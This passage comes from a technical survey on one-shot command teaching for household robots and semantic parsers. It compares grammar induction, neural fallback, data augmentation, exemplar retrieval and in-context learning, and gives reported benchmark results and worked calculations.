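- big one zud = zud-or-um

The prompt also shows the combinations "small one" and "small many", and the model must then give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have learned the answer in pretraining.

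The researchers compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models with downloadable weights. Six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model favoured. Pythia-12B, an older model with 12 billion parameters, copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, a newer one with 1.7 billion, applied the definitions.

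Training could turn a copying model into one that applied definitions. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then use them in answers. The model went from almost never writing the correct form to nearly always writing it. Ordinary text that merely contained definitions had no such effect. As with meta-learning, the model had to be trained to use definitions, and the benefit didn't extend far beyond what it was trained on. When the researchers trained five larger models on similar documents, none improved reliably on other composition tasks, and two became worse at SCAN with examples in the prompt.

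Models have more trouble learning from longer lessons. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from the model's input, such as an unfamiliar rule system or procedure. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the inputs average 10,400 tokens and that twelve existing methods brought only limited gains over giving the model the whole text. Newer models may do much better, and a low score on such long documents is weak evidence of how a model would handle a five-step chore. But the results do show that a model may fail to apply all the instructions in its input.

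### How much of the 2020 claim survives

The claim by Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang largely holds for weight updates. Training a network on one new pair does not reliably teach it that the mug can be replaced. The successes on COGS show that a network sometimes does generalise in this way when its other training data contain enough similar words. A designer would have to test this on the particular robot before relying on it, and check after each lesson that older commands still work.

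Some neural models can now generalise from a single example through in-context learning. The meta-trained transformer does so on SCAN, and several small language models apply unfamiliar definitions seen only in the prompt.

It is less certain whether they do so reliably. The strongest current models may well handle "wash the tomato" almost every time, but the experiments with invented endings covered only models with downloadable weights. Every question in those experiments also had a correct answer, so none of these tests measured whether a model abstains when a lesson doesn't cover the request. A model could apply every definition perfectly and still carry the table to the sink when asked to wash it.

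## Combining a grammar with a neural model

A grammar with the washing rule applies it to any object in its vocabulary, but won't recognise "clean" as a synonym for "wash". A neural model may recognise "clean", but may not learn from one lesson that other objects can take the mug's place. Because the two tend to fail on different sentences, researchers have combined them by using the neural model as a fallback for the grammar, using the grammar to generate training sentences for the neural model, and letting users' definitions steer a neural generator.

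### The neural model as a fallback

*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a fallback system called NQG-T5. NQG is a grammar-based parser that induces its rules from training pairs. T5 is a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, fine-tuned on the same pairs. The system returns NQG's program if NQG finds a parse, and T5's otherwise.

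The induction procedure starts with one rule for every training pair, so at first the grammar is just a list of memorised answers. It then looks for general rules that make some of these unnecessary. For example, it can split the pair "largest state" and largest(state) into a rule for "largest" followed by a slot and a rule for "state". The grammar must still be able to produce every training pair, and each change must lower a total cost:

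cost = a × (number of slots) + b × (number of other symbols) − Σ log₂(share of a sentence's parses that give the right program)

The symbol counts penalise a large grammar, and the sum over the training sentences penalises an ambiguous one. A slot carries a smaller penalty than a word, so the procedure selects general rules unless they create too many wrong parses. Shaw and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 8 for questions about geography.

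At those prices, a single washing lesson is enough to produce a slot. Suppose the grammar already has a rule that turns "mug" into Mug, and the user teaches "wash mug" (leaving out "the"):

| Rule | Other symbols | Slots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| wash mug → GOTO Mug; PICKUP Mug; GOTO Sink; PUT Mug Sink; TOGGLE Faucet | 13 | 0 | 104 |
| wash _ → GOTO _; PICKUP _; GOTO Sink; PUT _ Sink; TOGGLE Faucet | 9 | 4 | 76 |

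The general rule scores better by 28, so the procedure would keep it and delete the other. The general rule requires an option that lets one slot fill several places in a program, which the researchers used for SCAN but not for the geography questions. However, NQG has only one type of slot, which accepts any phrase the grammar can parse. A separate check rejects malformed programs, but the program for washing a table is well formed, so it would pass.

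When a sentence has several parses, a neural network scores each use of a rule from the vectors of the words at either end of the phrase, and the system selects the parse with the highest total score.

Shaw and colleagues tested the system on SCAN, whose commands are generated by a program, and on two sets of questions written by people. GeoQuery's questions are about US geography, and Spider's are paired with queries in the database language SQL. Coverage here is the share of sentences for which the grammar gives an answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are right.

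| Test (all figures in %) | Coverage | Precision | Grammar alone | T5 alone | Grammar, then T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, four tests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.4 to 99.5 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 80.2 | 95.7 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, new program templates | 64.5 | 95.8 | 61.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 43.3 | 86.4 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | 43.7 | 94.1 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
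| Spider, random | 1.5 | 87.5 | 1.3 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

On SCAN, the procedure reduced 16,727 training pairs to 21 rules, and the resulting grammar solved every example. On Spider, it produced more rules (4,155) than there were training pairs (3,282), because the parts of an SQL query often don't correspond to phrases in the question. The combined system did well on Spider only because T5 answered almost all the questions.

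T5 scored 99.5% on SCAN's "jump" test without any grammar. The best of Lake and Baroni's networks, which started from random weights, scored 1.2%. T5 had probably learned in pretraining that "jump" is a verb like "walk". T5 had more trouble with unfamiliar program symbols. In the GeoQuery test with new combinations, 53% of its errors involved a symbol that had appeared in only one training example, and a user's new chore would also start with one example.

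### Coverage, precision and the fallback

If c is the grammar's coverage, p its precision and f the fallback's accuracy on the sentences that the grammar misses, then

overall accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × f

For the longer GeoQuery questions, the published figures imply that f is about 0.261:

0.433 × 0.864 + 0.567 × 0.261 = 0.522

Changing one number at a time shows where an improvement would help most.

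| Longer GeoQuery questions | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| As measured | 52.2 |
| Precision raised to 100% | 58.1 |
| Coverage raised to 60% | 62.3 |
| Fallback accuracy raised to 50% | 65.8 |

In practice, f may fall as c rises, because a grammar that covers more sentences usually leaves harder ones for the fallback.

Adding the grammar to T5 helps only if the grammar is more accurate than T5 on the sentences it covers. If the grammar covers a share c of the sentences, and on those its accuracy is p and T5's is t, the gain is c × (p − t). On the longer questions t works out at 0.561, so the gain is 0.433 × (0.864 − 0.561), or 13.1 percentage points. On the standard test, the two are equally accurate on the covered sentences, so the gain is zero.

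The formula does not account for the loss of abstention, which matters for a robot. Out of 100 longer questions, the grammar alone gets about 37 right and 6 wrong and gives no answer to 57. In the hybrid, T5 answers those 57 and gets about 15 right and 42 wrong. Some of the wrong programs might not run, but a robot that executed the rest would be much less reliable than one that used the grammar alone. A designer could reduce the damage by having the robot ask the user to confirm any program from T5.

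The fallback also does not correct the grammar's own errors. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found the same weakness in a system that looks up facts by matching words and has a second search method in reserve. When the researchers reworded the questions, the first method often still returned something, but not what was needed to answer them. They write that "a trigger keyed to finding nothing cannot detect finding the wrong thing". In the kitchen, the washing rule finds a parse for "wash the table", so the system never runs the neural model.

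*Prove What You Can* (2026) uses a similar fallback for logical reasoning. A language model writes a formal proof tree, and if the tree is still invalid after one retry, the system uses the model's ordinary step-by-step answer. The system also tries to repair proofs that leave the answer uncertain. Averaged over five models, this repair raised accuracy by 0.1 to 13.8 points, depending on the comparison. It is useful when the question has a definite answer, but a household robot should sometimes remain unsure.

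### The grammar as a source of training sentences

A grammar can also supply training data before the robot receives any requests. The designer samples sentence-program pairs from the grammar, adds them to the existing training data and trains a neural model on the mixture. The neural model then interprets the user's commands without the grammar.

*Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Jia and Liang, 2016) introduced this method for neural parsers. The procedure turns "what states border texas?" and a question about the highest mountain in Ohio into templates with a slot for a state, and adds Texas and Ohio to the list of states. It can then generate "what states border ohio?" with the correct program. Other rules insert whole phrases into a slot or join two questions into one longer example. In each pass through the data, about half the examples are new ones from the grammar.

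These samples provide the contrast that the toy network lacked when it learned only from "wash the coffee mug". If the training data also include "wash the tomato" and "wash the plate", with matching programs, the network can learn to treat the noun as a slot without storing the rule.

The network can still handle reworded instructions because it never has to match a sentence to a rule, and its training set includes the original sentences, with people's varied wording. The grammar therefore needs high precision but not high coverage. If it can't produce a sentence, the training data just lack that sentence, whereas a wrong pair trains the network on an error.

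The method raised the accuracy of Jia and Liang's neural parser from 85.0% to 89.3% on GeoQuery and from 76.3% to 83.3% on questions about air travel. It helped less on the crowdworkers' rewordings that Wang, Berant and Liang had collected for their overnight parser. The overnight parser got 58.8% of these right, while the neural parser got 75.8% without the extra sentences and 77.5% with the best set, so most of the improvement in handling wording came from the neural model.

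Swapping names alone accounted for only 0.4 points of the gain on GeoQuery. Jia and Liang's network could already copy a word from the question straight into the program, which had raised accuracy from 74.6% to 85.0%. Copying partly serves the same purpose as a slot, since a network that can copy "iowa" doesn't need to have seen it in training.

Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, showed that sampling doesn't require a full grammar. The method, GECA, treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur in exactly the same surroundings at least once. Suppose a kitchen robot's training data include these pairs:

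- go to the mug: GOTO Mug
- go to the tomato: GOTO Tomato
- wash the mug: GOTO Mug; PICKUP Mug; GOTO Sink; PUT Mug Sink; TOGGLE Faucet

The first two examples differ only in the object, so GECA can replace "mug" with "tomato" throughout the third and produce a correct training example for washing a tomato. If the data also include "go to the table", the same kind of swap will produce an incorrect example for washing a table.

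GECA added 395 examples to the 12,620 in SCAN's "jump" training set, and the accuracy of an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network rose from 0% to 87%. The only evidence that "jump" could replace other verbs came from three one-word commands, "run", "walk" and "look". Without them, GECA would have produced no new uses of "jump".

The gains were smaller on questions that people wrote. Accuracy on GeoQuery programs with new structures rose from 39% to 49% for SQL and from 62% to 65% for logical formulas. On SCHOLAR, another set of database questions, GECA didn't help, partly because its queries reuse few parts. Andreas checked 100 of the examples GECA generated for GeoQuery and found that 98 had the right meaning, but GECA also produced a river called Florida and a question about the population of an area.

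### Comparing the two uses of a grammar

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) compared fallback and sampling in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, using the same grammar for both. Their system, CSL, induces its rules much as NQG does and learns how likely each rule is in a given context. They sampled 100,000 sentence-program pairs from CSL and fine-tuned T5 on an equal mix of original and sampled examples.

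The last two columns cover only the sentences that the grammar couldn't parse. The calendar tests, whose requests combine calendar events with an organisation's staff, come from the earlier comparison of fine-tuning and prompting.

| Accuracy (%) | Coverage | T5 alone | Fallback | T5 with samples | Uncovered: T5 alone | Uncovered: T5 with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, new templates | 61.0 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
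| GeoQuery, new combinations | 44.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 74.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 29.0 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 67.8 | 35.4 | 61.3 |
| Calendar, 8 combined examples | 6.6 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 51.6 | 33.4 | 50.1 |
| Calendar, 32 combined examples | 13.0 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 56.7 | 67.8 |

Sampling beat fallback every time, mainly because it also helped with sentences outside the grammar, where a fallback system can do no better than T5. With eight combined examples, the grammar parsed only 6.6% of the test sentences, yet its samples raised T5's accuracy by 16.9 points. This is good evidence that a network can learn structure from a grammar and apply it to sentences the grammar doesn't cover. Sampling lowered accuracy by only about one point on calendar requests that didn't combine the two subjects.

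The result doesn't show that the network will accept a new verb for a new chore. The sentences the grammar doesn't cover differ from the training data in both structure and wording, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. The samples vary the object but not the verb. If every sampled washing sentence contains "wash", the network can rely on that exact word, as robot policies do after fine-tuning on one wording per task.

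Paraphrases could fill this gap. Andreas suggests combining GECA with methods that reword training sentences, and Li and colleagues' results with 210 phrasings indicate that training on paraphrases can work for robots. For a new chore, a language model could first generate "clean the mug" and "give the mug a wash", and the grammar could then swap the objects in each.

*Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) reports better results from sampling new programs than from GECA, which splices existing pairs together. Newer language models may need less help with new combinations. In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025), Mistral-large scored 83.3 when the test items used only combinations shown in its prompt, and 76.5 when every item required a combination not shown there.

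### Definitions that steer a generator

*Neural Abstractions* (Burns, Manning and Li, 2021) addresses a different weakness of taught commands, that a fixed program may not suit new surroundings. Users modified houses in the building game Minecraft by talking to a virtual agent. The command "build a roof" calls a neural network that takes the house as input and predicts one block after another, so different houses get different roofs, whereas "dancer" in Voxelurn always builds the same structure.

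The researchers trained such generators for 26 labels, including "wall", "fence" and "window". A command can set a generator's starting point and number of blocks, from 2 for "tiny" to 100 for "huge". Users can also place some blocks for the generator to continue from. A neural parser translates the basic commands into these settings.

A user can define "build a skylight" as "build a tiny window on top of the roof". This adds a new kind of object without training a new generator, because a small window on top of a roof is a skylight. Other definitions combine several steps. For example, "make the house taller" removes the roof, builds a huge wall and adds a large roof.

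Eleven people attempted the qualifying task, and four went on to the main experiment. They defined 38 commands, and by the end of 191 exchanges, 27.7% of the utterances came from users' definitions. People did use the commands, but the researchers had asked them to define some and then repeat their changes on a second house. All the users said their commands transferred. The researchers inspected the results and found that they varied a lot, which suggested that users had different ideas of what counted as a successful transfer.

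The experiment changed the house while keeping the taught sentence the same, so it tested neither lexical flexibility nor one-shot generalisation as defined here. The definitions had no slots. The researchers had stored a definition of "build a skylight" before the experiment, yet the users' commands include a separate definition for "build a large skylight". The system looked up definitions by comparing averaged word vectors, but Burns and colleagues say that with so little data the lookup worked essentially as a dictionary.

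A similar generator for a kitchen robot might adapt "put the mug in the sink" to a sink that already contains plates, but it would not infer that the tomato could replace the mug.

### When a user rewords the lesson

None of these studies taught a system one command and then varied the command's argument and wording separately, but the systems' mechanisms suggest what would happen if one were taught "wash the mug".

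| | Fallback | Training on samples | Steered generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wash the tomato" | works if the rule has a slot | likely to work after retraining | needs another definition |
| "clean the mug" | depends on a model that hasn't learned the chore | may work, especially with paraphrases | probably needs another definition |
| "clean the plate" | same problem as "clean the mug" | may work, but needs both abilities | probably needs another definition |
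| Change after the lesson | a new rule | a new rule, new samples and retraining | a stored definition |

Fallback helps least when the user rewords a newly taught command. The grammar has the washing rule but has no entry for "clean", so the system passes the sentence to the neural model. That model may represent "clean" as similar to "wash", but it hasn't been trained on this user's steps for washing. Fallback provides no way to combine the neural model's word similarity with the grammar's rule. Fine-tuning the neural model on the lesson as well would bring back the problem of learning from a single pair.

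Fallback is quicker to update, however, because a designer can add the washing rule at once. NQG's scoring network has a separate learned vector for each rule, so it would need training to rank the new one properly, but this matters only when a sentence has competing parses. Retraining takes longer. Qiu and colleagues needed up to an hour and a half on eight graphics processors for the grammar's probabilities, and up to six hours on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips for T5. A robot could use the new rule immediately and retrain overnight, but the retraining would not help a user who says "clean the mug" a minute after the lesson.

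### Newer combinations

One way to connect the two kinds of knowledge is to reverse the order, so that the neural model interprets the wording and the grammar checks the result. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) fine-tunes Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, to turn a robot command into an action with named roles, such as bringing a book to a couch. A hand-written grammar then checks the action and its roles against a fixed list and replaces known synonyms with standard names. If the output is invalid, the system sends the error back to the model for another attempt, and it returns an empty command if it still can't get a valid one.

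Their percentages imply these counts for the 66 test commands:

| | Matches the reference | Valid but different | No valid command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar alone | 14 | 33 | 19 |
| Language model alone | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Language model, then grammar | 32 | 18 | 16 |

The combination did best, though by only eight commands, and it still failed to match the reference on more than half of the test. Some of the 18 mismatches were small, with 11 outputs sharing at least three quarters of their content with the reference. But the grammar can check only whether a command has an allowed form, so "Bring the book to the couch" passes even if the user asked for the laptop. The list of actions is also fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after a user taught a new one.

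A language model could instead write the grammar rules. After the washing lesson, it might propose one rule that accepts "wash", "clean" and "rinse". The user could approve the synonyms before the robot acts on them. The grammar would then apply the rule exactly, without retraining.

Models vary greatly in their ability to write grammars from a few examples. With the simpler of two baseline methods in *HyGenar* (2025), GPT-4o produced a grammar with the right meaning in 84% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 37%. A search that repeatedly modified and selected candidate grammars raised these figures to 93% and 61%.

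*GlossoGen* (2026) uses GPT 5.5 to work out the grammar of a code that AI agents developed among themselves. The model writes a first version of the grammar, then repairs it using messages that fail to parse. Similarly, after failing once to parse "clean the mug", a household robot could add a rule that also covers "clean the plate".

Such a robot would still depend on the model inferring the right rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could infer the hidden rules of text games from demonstrations. The models succeeded on only some tasks, and techniques that improved their inferences about objects' attributes did not reliably improve their inferences about procedures. A spoken lesson is easier in one respect, because the user states the steps, but the model still has to decide whether "wash" should accept every object or only those that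 fit in the sink. If it decided wrongly, a grammar would repeat the mistake every time the rule applied.

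## Retrieving a taught example by similarity

In a fallback system, the neural model that might recognise "clean" can't use the grammar's rule for washing. Karamcheti and colleagues connect the two by using a neural network to choose among the taught commands. Their parser stores each taught command with its program as an exemplar. The network only selects the exemplar most similar to a new sentence, and the parser takes the program from that exemplar.

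### How the exemplar parser works

After the lesson about the coffee mug, the parser replaces the mug with a slot in both the sentence and the program. The sink and the faucet stay fixed because the user's sentence doesn't mention them. Karamcheti and colleagues call a sentence with slots in place of its object names a lifted utterance, in this case "wash OBJ". The stored pair looks just like the grammar's washing rule, but a new sentence doesn't have to contain the word "wash" to match it. When the user says "clean the tomato", the parser takes these steps:

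1. It searches the sentence for object names, using a list that the designers wrote by hand. The entry for Mug, for example, contains "coffee mug", "mug" and "cup". The parser finds "tomato", makes a note of the object Tomato, and lifts the sentence to "clean OBJ". If a name fits several objects, as "table" fits a dining table and a coffee table, the parser chooses the one closest to the robot.
2. It drops small words such as "the", "up" and "from". A neural network then turns the remaining words into a single vector, starting from ready-made word vectors and taking account of word order.
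3. It compares this vector with the vectors of all the stored lifted utterances and finds the nearest ones.
4. If none is near enough, it returns NOT-SURE.
5. Otherwise, it takes the programs of the utterances that are near enough and puts Tomato in their slots.
6. It discards any program that would fail in the simulator, such as one that picks something up when the robot's hand is full. A second network ranks the rest, using the original sentence and the state of the kitchen, and the robot runs the best one.

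The parser splits a sentence such as "go to the mug and pick it up" at "and", then interprets each part separately.

The network in the second step learns from pairs of lifted utterances. Two wordings of PICKUP OBJ form a positive pair because they share a program, while "open OBJ" and "close OBJ" form a negative pair. If φ(f) and φ(g) are the vectors of two lifted utterances f and g, the predicted probability that they share a program is

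p(same program) = σ(a × cos(φ(f), φ(g)) + b)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and a and b are numbers the parser learns. The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the result into a probability. A higher similarity always gives a higher probability, so setting a maximum distance works like setting a minimum probability.

The following example uses invented similarities, with a = 10, b = −7 and a minimum probability of 0.5. The only relevant lesson is "wash the coffee mug".

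| New sentence | Similarity to "wash OBJ" | Probability | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wash the tomato" | 1.00 | 0.95 | washes the tomato |
| "clean the tomato" | 0.90 | 0.88 | washes the tomato |
| "dry the tomato" | 0.92 | 0.90 | washes the tomato |
| "give the tomato a wash" | 0.65 | 0.38 | "not sure" |

### Where each property comes from

The parser generalises to new objects from one example because it replaces object names with slots, as a grammar does. "Wash the tomato" and "wash the coffee mug" both become "wash OBJ", so they have the same vector and a similarity of exactly 1, even if the network has learned nothing.

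Lexical flexibility comes from the network's vectors. The parser has already removed the object, so "clean the plate" is no harder than "clean the mug", which the other hybrids do not guarantee.

The program for washing is new, so "wash OBJ" forms a negative pair with each of the 44 starting sentences. Training on these pairs moves "wash" away from the primitive commands but doesn't move it towards "clean". Any similarity between the two verbs has to come from the ready-made word vectors, and the network has to preserve it.

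Those vectors may also place "dry" close to "wash", because people talk about both in kitchens. In the invented example, "dry" is slightly closer to "wash" than "clean" is, so no threshold can accept "clean" and reject "dry". The user could fix this by teaching the robot to dry, which would add a negative pair, or by teaching it that "clean the mug" means the same steps as "wash the mug", which would add a positive pair.

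The real threshold has a similar weakness. Karamcheti and colleagues set it so that 90% of the programs the parser accepts on a validation set are correct, with a lower limit to keep the parser from abstaining too often. A parser that exactly meets this target still gets one accepted command in ten wrong. The validation sentences are also variations on the primitive commands, so they are little help in deciding how far apart two names for a new chore should be.

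The parser doesn't learn object names, so for objects it has the same limitation as a grammar with a fixed vocabulary. "Wash the cup" works because "cup" is in the entry for Mug, but if "tumbler" isn't in the list, the parser finds no object to replace. A longer list would help in a small kitchen, but the gap is serious for a robot that meets many objects, given that object synonyms caused the largest losses for VLAs in LIBERO-Para.

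Dropping small words makes the parser more tolerant, but sometimes those words matter. If a user taught it to move things between places, "move the mug from the table to the counter" and "move the mug to the counter from the table" would both become "move OBJ OBJ OBJ". If the parser then filled the slots in the order the objects appear, the robot would move the mug the wrong way for one of the sentences. The parser's check for programs that can't run wouldn't catch this, because both programs can run. Karamcheti and colleagues expect their system to fail on "wash the table" too, despite that check.

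After each task, the parser retrains on everything the user has taught it, so the user can use a new command in the next task. Retraining took 28 to 63 seconds on a small cloud computer without a graphics processor.

### The user study

Karamcheti and colleagues tested the exemplar parser and a baseline with 20 Mechanical Turk workers each. Each worker completed five tasks in a row from one of seven types, such as putting an object somewhere or cooling it first. Every worker had a separate copy of the system, which started from the 44 sentences and learned only from that worker.

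The baseline was a sequence-to-sequence model like Jia and Liang's, preceded by a simple grammar that handled the primitive commands. The researchers added the grammar because users got stuck without it. This made the baseline a fallback system, although its grammar didn't learn new rules from users.

The main measure was

normalised length = utterances the user needed / primitive actions the task required

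A user who gives one primitive command at a time and makes no mistakes scores 1. Lower scores mean that single utterances trigger several actions, as taught commands do.

Averaged over all tasks, the systems did not differ clearly. Both ended near a normalised length of 1, with the exemplar parser dipping slightly below it after five tasks. The large gap appeared in one complex type of task, picking up an object, cooling it and putting it somewhere, which takes at least 12 primitive actions. Users of the exemplar parser reached a normalised length of about 0.2 there, or two to three utterances for a 12-action task, and taught many more commands than users of the baseline.

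That result comes from only three users, and the researchers singled out this task from seven types. One person who enjoyed teaching could account for much of the difference. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that people reuse taught commands more in complex tasks, but say they would need more users to confirm this. The idea is plausible, because a single command for a whole task could save 11 utterances each time if the task has 12 actions, but only three if it has four.

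Most users fell back on primitive commands. In the baseline, the grammar handled 713 of the 793 utterances that the system parsed, which left 80 for the neural model. (The paper gives this number as 70, but its figure of 10.1% matches 80.) The neural model therefore handled an average of four utterances per worker, so the study hardly tested the model that the exemplar parser was supposed to improve on.

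Karamcheti and colleagues attribute the fallback partly to convenience and partly to a lack of trust. People expect a single lesson to carry over to other requests, but they cannot see what the robot has learned. When it misinterprets a taught command, they return to commands they know will work. If so, even a fairly small number of errors could lead people to stop giving lessons, and therefore to stop using one-shot generalisation.

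The study also does not show how much the neural similarity contributed. A version of the exemplar parser that accepted only exact matches would still have generalised from mugs to tomatoes, but the researchers did not test one. They did not measure how often taught commands worked with new objects or new wordings either. The design has a mechanism for lexical flexibility and another for one-shot generalisation, but the user study is weak evidence that the two work well together.

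### Replacing the parts that don't fit

The parser that Lu and colleagues had presented a year earlier, Look-up and Adapt, doesn't need a list of object names. It retrieves a similar sentence, finds the parts of its program that don't fit the new request, and replaces them with parts of other stored programs. A short example from the paper has three pairs in memory:

- "John": john
- "Mary": mary
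- "Mary's parents": (field parent mary)

Given "John's parents", the parser retrieves the third pair, whose sentence is the most similar. For each piece of the retrieved program, one network finds the relevant words in the new sentence, and another estimates the probability that the piece and the words don't match. The parser keeps parent because it matches "parents". The piece mary lines up with "John" but doesn't match it, so the parser searches the memory again, concentrating on the word "John". It retrieves john and puts it in mary's place, giving (field parent john). The procedure is recursive, so if the replacement doesn't fit either, the parser can adapt it in the same way.

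This is more flexible than a fixed slot, but it allows more errors. The washing program has six arguments (Mug, Mug, Sink, Mug, Sink and Faucet). To wash a tomato, the parser would have to replace Mug all three times and keep Sink and Faucet, which the sentence doesn't mention. If it made each decision correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would get the whole program right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The exemplar parser instead makes one substitution and applies it throughout the program.

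Lu and colleagues tested their parser on six subject areas, with requests such as "the hometown field of john". They ran one test with new grammar rules added to a subject the parser had trained on, and another with an entirely new subject. The memory held one example of each new rule, and each score is the percentage of 96 test sentences parsed correctly.

| Subject | New rules: Look-up and Adapt | New rules: sequence-to-sequence | New subject: Look-up and Adapt | New subject: sequence-to-sequence |
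|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45.9 | 20.1 | 41.8 | 5.2 |
| Restaurant | 61.7 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 29.2 |
| Event | 85.5 | 26.1 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Course | 79.2 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Animal | 63.6 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 35.5 |
| Vehicle | 87.6 | 18.8 | 11.5 | 12.5 |

Look-up and Adapt was far ahead on new rules in a known subject. It was ahead on only three of the six new subjects, and its lead on one of them, events, was about three sentences.

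The researchers traced the failures to the encoders, the networks that turn sentences and programs into vectors. When they trained the encoders on all six subjects and the rest of the parser on only five, accuracy on the sixth rose to between 96.9% and 100%. The procedure for finding and replacing parts therefore transfers well if the vectors are good. But the encoders' training included the sixth subject, so the result doesn't show that the parser can learn a new subject from a few examples. Encoders with much broader pretraining might do better, but these experiments didn't test any.

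Two simplifications make the results hard to apply to a robot. Lu and colleagues assumed that an oracle had filled the memory with exactly one suitable example for each grammar rule, and they call this manual selection "a big limitation". A household user won't choose examples so systematically. The sentences are also synthetic. The grammar varies them only a little, for instance by adding "field" or "instances", and it can produce requests as odd as "set fish instances 's family field with dog". The researchers planned to have people reword the sentences, but the published test includes no human rewording. The results are therefore evidence about new rules and combinations, but provide little evidence about whether the parser would treat "clean" like "wash".

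Look-up and Adapt also has no equivalent of NOT-SURE. It always takes the most probable entry in its memory, however poor the match.

### Giving the exemplars to a generator

A parser can also pass the retrieved examples to a neural model without specifying how to use them. *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation* (Pasupat, Zhang and Guu, 2021) describes CASPER, a system of this kind for requests to a digital assistant. CASPER finds the five stored requests most similar to a new one and adds them, with their programs, to the input of a fine-tuned T5 model, which generates the new program.

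T5 could learn to ignore the retrieved examples, because it can answer most familiar requests without them. Pasupat and colleagues therefore replaced the labels in half of the training data with random numbers. The label for making a call might be 42 in one training example and something else in the next, so T5 had to copy it from the retrieved programs. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning later used the same principle by giving words new meanings in every episode.

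The researchers tested CASPER on a new subject by leaving one, such as alarms or music, out of training and then adding 100 examples of it to the store without retraining the model.

| System | Accuracy on the new subject (%) |
|---|---|
| T5 without retrieval | 5.65 |
| CASPER | 43.9 |
| CASPER, trained only on random labels | 53.8 |
| T5, with the same 100 examples in its training data | 70.7 |

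CASPER can use new examples immediately, and its accuracy on the other subjects didn't fall. Retraining still gives much better results, which suggests using retrieval straight after a lesson and retraining later. But the 100 examples cover a whole subject with several kinds of request, so the test doesn't show how CASPER would handle one example of one command. The version trained only on random labels was also about four points worse than plain T5 on ordinary requests.

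Better retrieval would make CASPER more accurate. For about a fifth of the requests in the development data, none of the five retrieved programs had the right structure. When the researchers made sure that the examples had the right structure, the accuracy of a version of CASPER trained on the original labels rose from 84.7% to 92.4%.

The generator can also follow an example too closely. For the request "Do you have any reminders for me?", CASPER retrieved "do I have any reminders for today?", whose program has "I" as the person with the reminders. CASPER then chose "you" as the person instead of the correct "me". T5 got this request right without any examples.

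Pasupat and colleagues also trained CASPER to follow its examples more strictly when a tag is present. This helps when a developer has chosen suitable examples. But when they deliberately combined the tag with cooking examples, CASPER parsed "call Nicholas and Natasha" as a search for recipes with Nicholas and Natasha as ingredients. The exemplar parser has a limit on distance, so it would be more likely to return "not sure" if all its examples were so different from the request.

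### Retrieving demonstrations for VLAs

A VLA has no program to store, so its exemplars are recordings of a robot doing the task. *RICL*, by Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025), trains a VLA to use such recordings in its input. The researchers retrained a version of π0 on 400 recordings of 20 simple tasks, adding similar moments from other recordings of the same task to each input. When the robot faces a new task, the system repeatedly searches that task's recordings for the four moments that look most like the current view from the top camera. It gives the model the images and robot positions from those moments, along with the movements that followed.

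The system then blends the closest recorded movement with the model's own prediction. If d is the distance between the two images,

output = e^(−10d) × recorded movement + (1 − e^(−10d)) × model's prediction

The recorded movement has a weight of 37% at a distance of 0.1 and less than 1% at 0.5. The exemplar parser abstains when nothing in its memory is close enough, whereas RICL relies more on the model and the robot keeps moving.

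With 20 recordings for each of eight new tasks, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 31.25% (from 2 to 25 of 80 attempts). Fine-tuning the original model on the same recordings worked about as well (31.67%), and fine-tuning the RICL model on them worked much better (61.67%). Sridhar and colleagues varied the number of recordings in only one task. Five were too few there, and they conclude that RICL needs at least ten, which is much more work for the user than explaining a chore once.

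RICL's search ignores the instruction, so rewording a command can't disturb it. But the instruction can't guide the search either, which becomes a problem when one store holds recordings of several tasks. Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help?*, put 20 recordings for each of 25 simulated tasks in the same store. When they searched with images from successful recordings, 87.2% of the retrieved moments came from the right task. With images from the robot's own attempts, this fell to 51.8%. The search confused tasks that share a scene, such as putting a bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and putting it on top of the cabinet.

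A retrieved moment from another task can be useful if the movement is the same. The robot always succeeded at turning on a stove, although most of the recordings it used showed someone turning on the stove and then putting a pan on it. Overall, searching by image gave a success rate of 40.0%, compared with 26.0% for choosing moments at random. Liu and colleagues excluded tasks on which the model never succeeded in ten preliminary attempts, so these rates don't apply to new tasks in general.

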